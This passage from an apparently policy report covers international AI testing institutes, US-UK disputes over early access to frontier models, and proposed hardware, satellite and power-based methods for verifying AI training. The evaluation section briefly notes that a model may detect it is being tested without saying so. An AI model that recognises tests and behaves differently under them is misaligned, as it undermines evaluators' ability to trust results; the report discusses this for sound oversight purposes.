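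In the third exercise, in 2025, the same nine members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The members ran several models, some with published weights and some without, on tasks from public benchmarks. They were mainly interested in problems with the testing methods, so the exercise provides little evidence about which agent was safer.

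Testing agents is harder because an agent takes many steps, and two institutes may disagree about which steps matter. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

The exercises have given the institutes experience of working together and some warnings about testing methods, but they have not produced a published figure for how closely each institute's results agree with the others'. Metrologists would expect such a figure from a key comparison. Without it, a government that receives another member's test result still has to decide for itself how far to trust it. The first two exercises also used models that anyone could download, so they did not test whether the institutes could cooperate on a model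 that its developer wanted to keep secret.

### Agreeing on how to test

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. They published their points of agreement in February 2026, in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

Some of the eight points of agreement are hard to object to. Evaluators should know why they are running a test, check their work, and write conclusions that non-specialists can understand. Other points would require many evaluators to change how they work. They should describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also match the test to its purpose, because a model's best possible performance can be very different from its performance in ordinary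 use. Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation should start from a specific account of how a model could cause harm
- what to prioritise when time and money are short
- which information to share
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a complete AI system, including its tools, and not just the model

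The questions about information and templates matter most for a shared measurement network. Weather services have a common code for their readings and a list of what they must send, but NAAIMES has not yet agreed on an equivalent of either.

Three institutes had published their own answers by July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. The French institute recommended that evaluators first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and go further only if they see reason to. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model or train it to pass the test.

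The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice guide the same month, when members met in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who do not work for the developer, and covers only existing automated tests. It recommends that evaluators first define the ability they want to measure and explain why a particular benchmark measures it. They should also check that the benchmark is not too easy and consider whether its questions have leaked into training data.

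The next step, which the guide calls elicitation, is to find prompts and settings that bring out the ability. Evaluators can easily overestimate the ability at this step. Suppose a model's true success rate on a 200-question benchmark is 60%, and an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts and reports the highest score. If chance errors were independent across prompts, the reported score would average about 66%. In practice the exaggeration would be smaller, because different prompts tend to fail on the same questions.

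To avoid this, evaluators should split the questions into three separate sets. They try out ideas on a handful of questions, adjust the prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the total, and report a score only from the remaining 20 to 30%. Using fewer questions makes the score less precise. With 200 questions, the last set might contain 45, and a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 7 points for the full 200. According to the guide, these shares are only a rule of thumb, and the number of questions matters more than the percentage. A small benchmark may therefore be unsuitable for this kind of test.

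Evaluators should give the model several attempts at each question and explain how they combined them. This choice can make more difference than which model they test. If a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts, then over five attempts:

Chance of at least one success: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Chance of at least three successes: 6%

The first figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying until something works, and the second is more relevant if a hospital needs the model to be reliable. Two institutes could correctly report 67% and 6% for the same model.

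The remaining advice is that evaluators should save complete logs of what the model and the grader did, along with the model version, the software version and all the settings. They should check samples of the AI grader's decisions against human judgements. They should also read some of the transcripts, because a model may have found the answers online or refused a question it could have answered. If the model mentions that it seems to be in a test, evaluators should report that, though a model may also detect a test without mentioning it.

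These rules would make results from different institutes much easier to compare, but evaluators do not have to follow them. Nearly every instruction uses the word "should", and the network does not inspect or certify anyone. The guide excludes tests of agents, tests of a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and measurements of how it tends to behave. Those are the tests governments most need after the agent incidents of 2026. The members plan to cover agents next.

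The guide also does not cover how to interpret the results, although the members had planned in 2024 to work towards a shared approach. Interpretation is partly political, because two governments can agree that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether a company should release it.

### Which results the institutes could share

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes a way to decide what information to share, a question the members had left open. She focuses on the British and American institutes because they had the best access to unreleased models. Under her method, an institute first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, agreement or skills among the members. If it would, the institute then asks whether the information is commercially secret, and whether a leak could help someone build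 more capable models or threaten national security.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Do not share with the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Unfinished research | Results from unreleased models |
| Standards for evaluations and risk management | Risk estimates and forecasts of AI capabilities | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Detailed testing methods | Model weights and other company secrets |
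| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results, once a model is public | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

Sharing would benefit the institutes that give as well as those that receive. If the members agree on how to test, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Institutes with little experience could also take on part of the research. The British and American governments might gain credibility, because other countries would have some evidence that the two governments took risks to foreigners seriously.

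The main risk for an institute is losing the trust of the companies. Companies that share their models voluntarily can stop if an institute passes their secrets to nine other institutes. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. A criminal might use a leaked test method to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and a rival government might learn from a leaked result which research is worth copying. Thurnherr also warns that the institutes' methods could become too similar.

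Her lists are sensible for a network without a treaty or common security rules. But the results that would give other governments time to prepare come from unreleased models, and those are in the last column. Under her proposal, NAAIMES could agree on methods and compare results after a model's release, but it could not warn its members about a model before its release. She suggests that institutes might still share sensitive information with individual allies they trust.

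Some government institutes already work together on testing. The British and American institutes have a memorandum of understanding on research and testing. In November 2024 they published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In May 2026 AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work together on testing practices.

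In October 2026, the UK and Canada renewed a 2024 agreement. In the text published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they promise regular exchanges on new AI capabilities, risks and testing methods. They will also "explore" exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations, and will work on common security standards. Sensitive reports will go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

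The Five Eyes already have secure channels and long experience of keeping each other's secrets, so sharing results through them is practical. But France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union may then not see the most important results. The test-ban network instead gave all the treaty's signatories the same raw data. That was easier than sharing AI test results because earthquake recordings do not help anyone build a bomb.

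### Washington stops its own reports

AI companies are not the only ones that can keep information from foreign institutes. In 2026 the US government became an obstacle too.

In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for testing 30 days before release.

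About a week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to the version in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI did stop publishing the assessments, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

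The administration had a serious security argument. Anthropic's Mythos models were able to carry out cyberattacks, and attackers might learn from a detailed public report which abilities to look for. But some officials saw the order as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to take over CAISI's work. Both explanations may be true. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, wanted the centre to have more money and responsibility.

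CAISI continued to test models, and the reported order did not necessarily prevent it from sending results to other institutes in private. The United States also remained in NAAIMES, whose July guide lists it as a member. But without published results, foreign institutes could now compare their findings with CAISI's only if it chose to share them. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Foreign institutes would need to know how the United States runs its tests before they could rely on the results.

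British testing was not fully transparent either. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models before release. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models it was testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The export ban on two Anthropic models

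On 12 June the Commerce Department banned anyone who was not a US national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

AISI had tested both models before the ban. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was one of a handful of organisations with early access, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same debate, a peer complained that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it within days.

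The ban did not last long. On 26 June Anthropic announced that it could release Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5, which Anthropic said had stronger safeguards, became available worldwide the next day, and the company began working with the government to give more organisations access to Mythos, including some abroad.

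The US administration wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool away from hostile users. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, also attributes its behaviour to fear that China would get access and uncertainty about what the models could do. Those are understandable reasons to delay a release, but they do not explain why the ban also covered allied governments and network defenders.

Chatham House objected that shutting out foreign AI institutes would not make the United States better prepared for an international crisis. If an AI-assisted attack brought down banks in several countries, their governments would need to understand the model quickly and trust each other's information. Chatham House also pointed out that blocking a finished model does not stop companies from developing the next one. This second objection is weaker, because a delay can still give defenders time to fix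 weaknesses if they have access to the model.

Transformer reports that CAISI tested Mythos days before Anthropic took the model offline, but that its findings hardly affected the decision. The people who made the decision were free to ignore the findings, so even good measurements did not help much.

### The UK loses access and regains it

The next dispute began on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. AISI had not been able to test the model beforehand, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had received access. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American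 technology companies.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Its sources said the request came from Cairncross's office. An unnamed senior official defended the request because "they're American companies" and said Washington had the same policy for every new frontier model.

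Some later reports, including one in Kommersant, attribute the loss of Mythos 5.1 to this request. The dates do not fit well, because Anthropic had released that model three weeks before the models in Politico's report. Washington may have made an earlier request, as the official's comment suggests, or Anthropic may have decided on its own. AISI did test another American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its public release that month. This could still fit the policy if American testers had already finished with it.

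The American position is less extreme than a ban, since it only puts American testers first. But the June executive order asked companies for just 30 days of testing before release. If the Americans used all 30, a company would have to delay its release to give the UK's AISI any time. AISI would then often get its results only after the public had the model.

The United States could also lose useful information. Transformer found that the companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI but none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses and reported them privately. Even so, a second team with more staff and different methods is likely to find problems that the first one missed. AISI responded to the reports by saying that no country could deal alone with risks that cross borders.

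On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American companies could again give AISI early access. The newspaper credited lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

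Most public information about the September request and its reversal comes from press reports. Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But British ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1.

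When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution was justified, because AISI's access rests on voluntary agreements with the companies, and the White House had apparently been able to interrupt it with a request. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for making the deal possible. Kenya or Singapore could hardly secure access that way, and the reports of the reversal mention no similar deal for other members of NAAIMES.

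### The American centre moves closer to the White House

The same day, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials from the American centre would move to the White House. By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

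On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the story under a headline about the centre's independence. CAISSI still had no permanent director and was still not publishing its research.

Some people hope that the move will bring the centre more influence and money. That is plausible, since Transformer's main complaint was that nobody had to listen to the centre. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Other institutes cannot check for this while CAISSI publishes nothing, but they could repeat some of the tests if it published its results question by question.

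## Proposals to measure AI training through chips, power and data centres

AI institutes depend on companies, and apparently on the White House, for early access to American models. Physical measurement needs less cooperation, because outsiders can count, photograph or meter some of the chips, buildings and electricity used in training.

How much these proposals can measure depends on whose permission they need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods on that basis. A state can use five of them without the other side's consent: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three require a country to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The last two depend on chip makers, because the chips would report their location or any unauthorised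 use. Both were proposals in 2024. By the end of 2026, Nvidia was tracking the location of some of its chips, but chips that report on their own use were still being researched.

Some of the ten methods would not suit a shared network. For example, Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could use espionage to get data on a rival's power grid, but it would be unlikely to share that data with other members.

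### The size of a training run

Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP as an illustration. As Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recall in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a US executive order required developers to report runs above this size until January 2025. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run uses 40% of that capacity:

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

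2.9 million / 90 days = about 32,000 chips

32,000 × 1.4 kW = 45 MW

The 1.4 kilowatts include each chip's share of the server and network equipment. Cooling comes on top.

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 MW. Filled with these chips, it would hold about 676,000 and could finish the run in just over four days. Someone who knows only a site's size can therefore work out what it could do, but can't tell what it has done. Smaller sites could also complete the run. *AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so it would need about two months.

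The time available to notice a run of this size is also shrinking. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Researchers have proposed measurements at every stage, from the chip factory to the computation itself.

| Measurement | What it shows | Who must agree | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Chip makers, unless the records are public | Available, mostly as estimates |
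| Location register | Where each chip is | Chip makers and owners | In use for some Nvidia chips |
| Satellite and thermal images | The size of a site and whether it is running | Nobody, for satellites | Routine |
| Electricity data | How much power a site uses | The power company or site operator | Possible, but a rough guide to computation |
| Network, power and chip readings | Whether the chips are training a model | The site operator | Small experiments |
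| Records of the computation | What the chips computed | The developer, operator and chip maker | Unfinished research |

### Counting chips and keeping track of them

*Summary*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in March 2026, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres never train AI and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, so it has a strong interest in showing that they could verify a halt, although its summary openly describes the technical gaps.

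The simplest way to count chips is to add up what chip makers sell. Company accounts, customs records and large payments provide evidence of sales, and inspectors could count chips at the factory if its owner let them in. The count becomes less accurate as chips break, sit in storage or change hands. As a hypothetical example, if the world had ten million advanced chips and the records missed 1% of them, the 100,000 unrecorded chips would be enough for three of the 90-day runs above at the same time.

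Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with uranium and plutonium. A nuclear plant gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemised list of its material, which the agency compares with earlier lists and its own inspections to see whether anything is missing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 of the agency's tools and considers what an AI version of each would look like. Krawec rates a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre as sound in principle but hard to achieve for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

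A location register would show where the chips went. Servers at known locations can establish roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Combining measurements from several servers can narrow down the location. A slow connection makes the chip seem farther away than it is, so the method can usually confirm a country or region but not a building. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, and MIRI cautions that chip makers did not design current security features to resist a well-resourced attacker.

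At the end of 2026, the United States was close to making location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to require location tracking for these chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. The draft allowed tracking through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In early December, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it had passed one every year for half a century.

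In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could track chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

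Nvidia's conduct soon made his account more believable. In December it announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking where chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia would also inspect some sites in person. The company did not say what would happen to customers who refused. The tool's coverage is still modest, since Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a single Google site in Nebraska has computing power equivalent to 199,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

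This register is for American export controls. Its location data would help American officials find smuggled chips, but other governments would have no right to see the data. The law also would not cover the Ascend chips that Huawei makes and uses at Horinger. China has little reason to join a register that the United States controls. A shared network would need a register that lists both countries' chips and gives both countries the same access.

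### What satellites can see

Satellite imaging is the most developed of these methods and the only one that already produces open, regularly updated data. In high-resolution images, a large AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has rows of cooling units and backup generators, usually with an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the most useful clue because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat.

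Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate a data centre's power from pictures of its cooling equipment. They identify the type of equipment, count the units, measure the fans and compare them with manufacturers' specifications. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit for the building states. This capacity should lie between the power the computers need and the power the whole building needs, which Epoch AI assumes to be 1.2 times as much at Google. The computers could therefore draw between 175 and 210 MW, enough for 125,000 to 150,000 of the chips in the example.

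Epoch AI says its estimates of the computers' power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true value is therefore usually between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers once calculated 1,500 MW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was impossible for its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling system for another. The model does not work on some of Amazon's buildings because they have no visible fans.

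Researchers can reduce these errors by adding other evidence. American data centres need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits often list how many generators there are and how powerful they are. Companies sometimes announce how many chips they have installed. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Drones with thermal cameras can show whether a finished building is running, but unlike satellites, they have to get close to it.

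In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data centre, their type or their power use. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, accepts that images cannot show what is inside a building, but argues that they still support broad estimates of capacity and provide a check on what companies say. In its two case studies, a site in the United Arab Emirates and the first Colossus site in Memphis, company announcements did not always match the images. The report builds on Epoch AI's project, so it does not independently confirm the method.

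The sceptics' point about chips is still largely right. When Epoch AI has no direct information about the chips at a site, it infers their type from what the owner was buying at the time. This works reasonably well for a company that publishes accounts, but it would be much less reliable for a government that wanted to hide its purchases.

The database covered 86 sites in September 2026. By 6 November it accounted for an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the world total, which Epoch AI estimates from chip sales. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are public. Other countries are harder to cover, and so are data centres below 100 MW, even though the training run in the example needs only 45 MW.

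### What electricity data add

Satellite images show how much power a site could use, but measuring its actual use requires a meter. The power company and the site's operator both have the meter readings, so one of them would have to provide the data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting existing chips with power meters that can detect tampering and send readings to inspectors. These meters could not show what the chips were computing.

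Estimating computation from electricity use is difficult. The run in the example consumes about 97 gigawatt-hours, whether it takes 90 days or four. But if the developer used only 20% of the chips' capacity and the chips drew the same power, the same electricity would produce half as much computation. An outsider also has to subtract the power used for cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that a site typically uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computers, but the ratio varies with the design and the weather.

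At a large site, these uncertainties could hide an entire training run. A 946 MW data centre at full power consumes about 2,000 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, and the run would use less than 5% of that. If inspectors could account for the site's electricity only to within 5%, they could not rule out the run.

Electricity data are more useful when inspectors can compare them with a company's declaration. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. If a company said it had used 10% of its computing on research, auditors could check that claim against its electricity data, though they would still need a way to tell research from other uses.

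### Telling training from ordinary use

The most serious objection to physical monitoring is probably that training and ordinary use run on the same chips. An agreement that limited training would presumably let companies keep serving their customers, so monitors would have to tell the two apart. Until recently, there was little evidence on whether outsiders could do this if an operator did not cooperate.

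Training should be recognisable because, unlike ordinary use, it includes working backwards through the model and then updating the parameters. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use briefly drops.

Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, ordinary use of AI models and unrelated work such as video rendering. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the rest.

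A program that detects training but also flags about 3% of chips doing other work may not be accurate enough when training is rare. If inspectors checked 1,000 chips and ten were training, the program would probably flag all ten, but also about 30 of the others, so three out of four alarms would be false. Checking again helps only if the errors are random, and a harmless workload that looks like training once will probably look like training every time.

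The operator's own software reports these readings, so inspectors have to trust the operator unless the chip has protected hardware that can authenticate them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by using a probe that an inspector could own. It clamps around a chip's power cables and measures the current's magnetic field thousands or millions of times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip while it trained or ran 17 AI models or did non-AI work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in the program's training data.

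These results are encouraging, but the experiments were small. The probe study used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight together, while the run in the example needs 32,000. Programs trained on some data-centre chips usually worked on other data-centre chips, but they worked much less well when moved between data-centre chips and chips for home computers. Neither study lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training tasks, although developers now use it widely. A model spends much of its time producing answers during reinforcement learning, so this kind of training may look more like ordinary use.

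Both teams also disguised training, which made detection less reliable. With the built-in readings, the detection rate fell below half in the hardest case. Giving the programs examples of disguised training improved detection. In the probe study, the disguises also slowed training by more than a quarter, so a developer that cheated would need more time or extra chips. But each team designed its own disguises, and a government with a strong motive and a large budget might design better ones. Independent teams need to try to defeat these methods before anyone relies on them in a treaty.

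A third approach would work without requiring trust in the chip or the computer that controls it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) found that delays in a chip's responses and memory can reveal how it is being used. The paper presents this as a complement to other evidence, which seems right, since delays indicate how busy a chip is more than what kind of work it is doing.

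The network connecting the chips is another source of evidence. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange their results, which takes far more bandwidth than most other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that copy this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with what the operator says the chips are doing. Nobody has shown that this works on a real cluster, and suitable devices may not exist yet.

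### How much the readings give away

Operators will worry that a sensor might reveal more than it is meant to measure. Temperature and power readings do not contain a model's parameters or training data, but very detailed physical measurements can expose a model's design and its users' activity. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies in which attackers recovered the structure of a neural network and even its parameters from physical signals. A company would have strong reason to refuse to let a foreign inspector install an instrument that could do this.

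Inspectors may not need that much detail. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 measurements, their program was almost as accurate. A network could therefore agree on a maximum sampling rate and build sensors that cannot exceed it. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test whether a slower sensor protects a company's secrets, so someone would have to check this first.

The network devices are a harder case because the traffic between chips contains the model's calculations. Inspectors could analyse it only inside equipment that both sides had examined and that released only the final answer. Baker and colleagues therefore want the two sides to vet the devices together. They also want to limit monitoring to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months, so that it doesn't cover smaller companies and researchers.

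Russian stations in the test-ban network stopped sending data in 2019, which suggested that the network has a milder version of this problem. A sensor inside a data centre would always be close to a company's most valuable property, so the company would have a much stronger reason to switch it off.

### Records of what the chips computed

The strongest evidence would be a reliable record of the computation. A developer could save its model and data at regular intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each save. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, but an altered file would no longer match it. Inspectors could choose some intervals at random and repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trust.

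They would not need to repeat very much. In an invented example, a developer divides its record into 10,000 segments and 100 of them are false. If inspectors repeat 300 segments chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

Inspectors would repeat only 3% of the work. Two chips can get slightly different results from the same calculation, for instance because they add the numbers in a different order. Inspectors would therefore have to decide how much difference to accept without missing real discrepancies.

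Repeating calculations tests only what the developer has declared, so it cannot reveal a second training run left out of the record. Baker and colleagues therefore combine it with power sensors to check whether the declared work adds up to the site's total, and with other methods to look for secret sites. As the earlier calculation shows, however, a small error in the total could hide a substantial run.

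Chips could also record their own activity. They would start only approved software, log what they did and sign the log with a secret key. This could give inspectors the most precise evidence with the least human access, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. China would probably not trust an Nvidia chip's records of an American company's activity, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects it to take a few years to develop such features and install them in enough of the world's chips. It suggests starting with companies' own reports and records that are difficult to falsify.

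Baker and colleagues are more optimistic than most about the long term. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: features built into chips, network devices, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They say they found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, including attempts to cheat. But these are proposed solutions rather than working devices, and their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. They acknowledge that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the three technical sources.

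*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the full report behind MIRI's summary, argues that inspectors inside a data centre can often replace technology that does not exist yet. They could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately. This replaces an engineering problem with a political one. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a handful of inspections a year at remote earthquake sites, and a frontier data centre contains far more that its owner would want to hide from a rival.

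The UN Scientific Advisory Board offers an alternative for the most sensitive work, in which rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. Both sides could watch its construction and control entry. The centre would suit checks on sample calculations or tests of secret models better than ordinary training, because no company would want to run its whole business there.

### Keeping up with better algorithms

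All of these methods depend on powerful models needing a lot of computation, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a rate invented for illustration. After three years, a developer could match the 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 4,000 chips running for 90 days at less than 6 MW. A satellite analyst would probably overlook a site that small, and inspectors could not visit every such site.

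Developers can also spread one training run across several sites. MIRI counts distributed training and more efficient algorithms among the main unsolved problems for verification. A network that focused on the largest data centres would give anyone avoiding it a reason to use smaller ones.

The measurements are still useful despite these problems. Companies with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms, so the largest runs will probably continue to produce many of the most capable models. Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model can run at the same time. The network could lower its threshold as algorithms improved, but each reduction would bring more sites and more innocent users under monitoring, and at some point that burden would become unreasonable. Physical measurement is therefore best suited to detecting a small number of very large projects while they remain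 that large.

### What could start without a treaty

The easiest step is to collect public information, which needs no one's permission. The IAEA runs a database that searches news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media twice a day for information about nuclear programmes. It tags each item by country and facility, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries. Krawec rates a public version for AI as highly feasible. Epoch AI already does much of this for data centres, but a shared network could assign each country or region to an institute familiar with the local language and planning rules. That would address the bias towards the United States in Epoch AI's database.

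Krawec ranks voluntary reporting by companies next, with medium feasibility. Companies already publish some information about their models and could add summaries of the computation they used, but they can leave out whatever they like. To address this, she proposes comparing public information, companies' reports and outsiders' own measurements, as the IAEA does.

The proposed Open Compute Verification Observatory would provide better data for the workload experiments. Publicly funded computing centres would publish readings from their chips, labelled with what the chips were doing at the time. Switzerland's Alps cluster is one candidate, because it has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and researchers have used it to train Apertus, an open model whose training data are also public. A public cluster can provide labelled readings from many chips, whereas academic laboratories have few chips and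 frontier companies keep their labels secret.

The Observatory could begin with the readings that chips already produce, then add power probes, network devices and signed records. Several teams could measure the same training run and compare their results, as metrologists do in a key comparison. They could also find out how error rates change as the number of chips increases from eight to thousands, which matters more at this stage than further improving accuracy in the laboratory.

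The main objection is that only cooperative institutions would take part, and they are not the ones causing concern. A company might also enrol one harmless cluster to avoid stricter checks elsewhere. The Observatory's real use would be to develop and test the methods, as the seismologists' trials did before the test-ban treaty, though both criticisms would be fair if it were presented as verification.

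Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the people working on this technology as a small group of engineers. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. He argues that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to check that the centres stayed off. Better instruments would let data centres keep serving customers during a pause, so governments would give up much less by agreeing to one.

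## Sharing reports of AI incidents and use across borders

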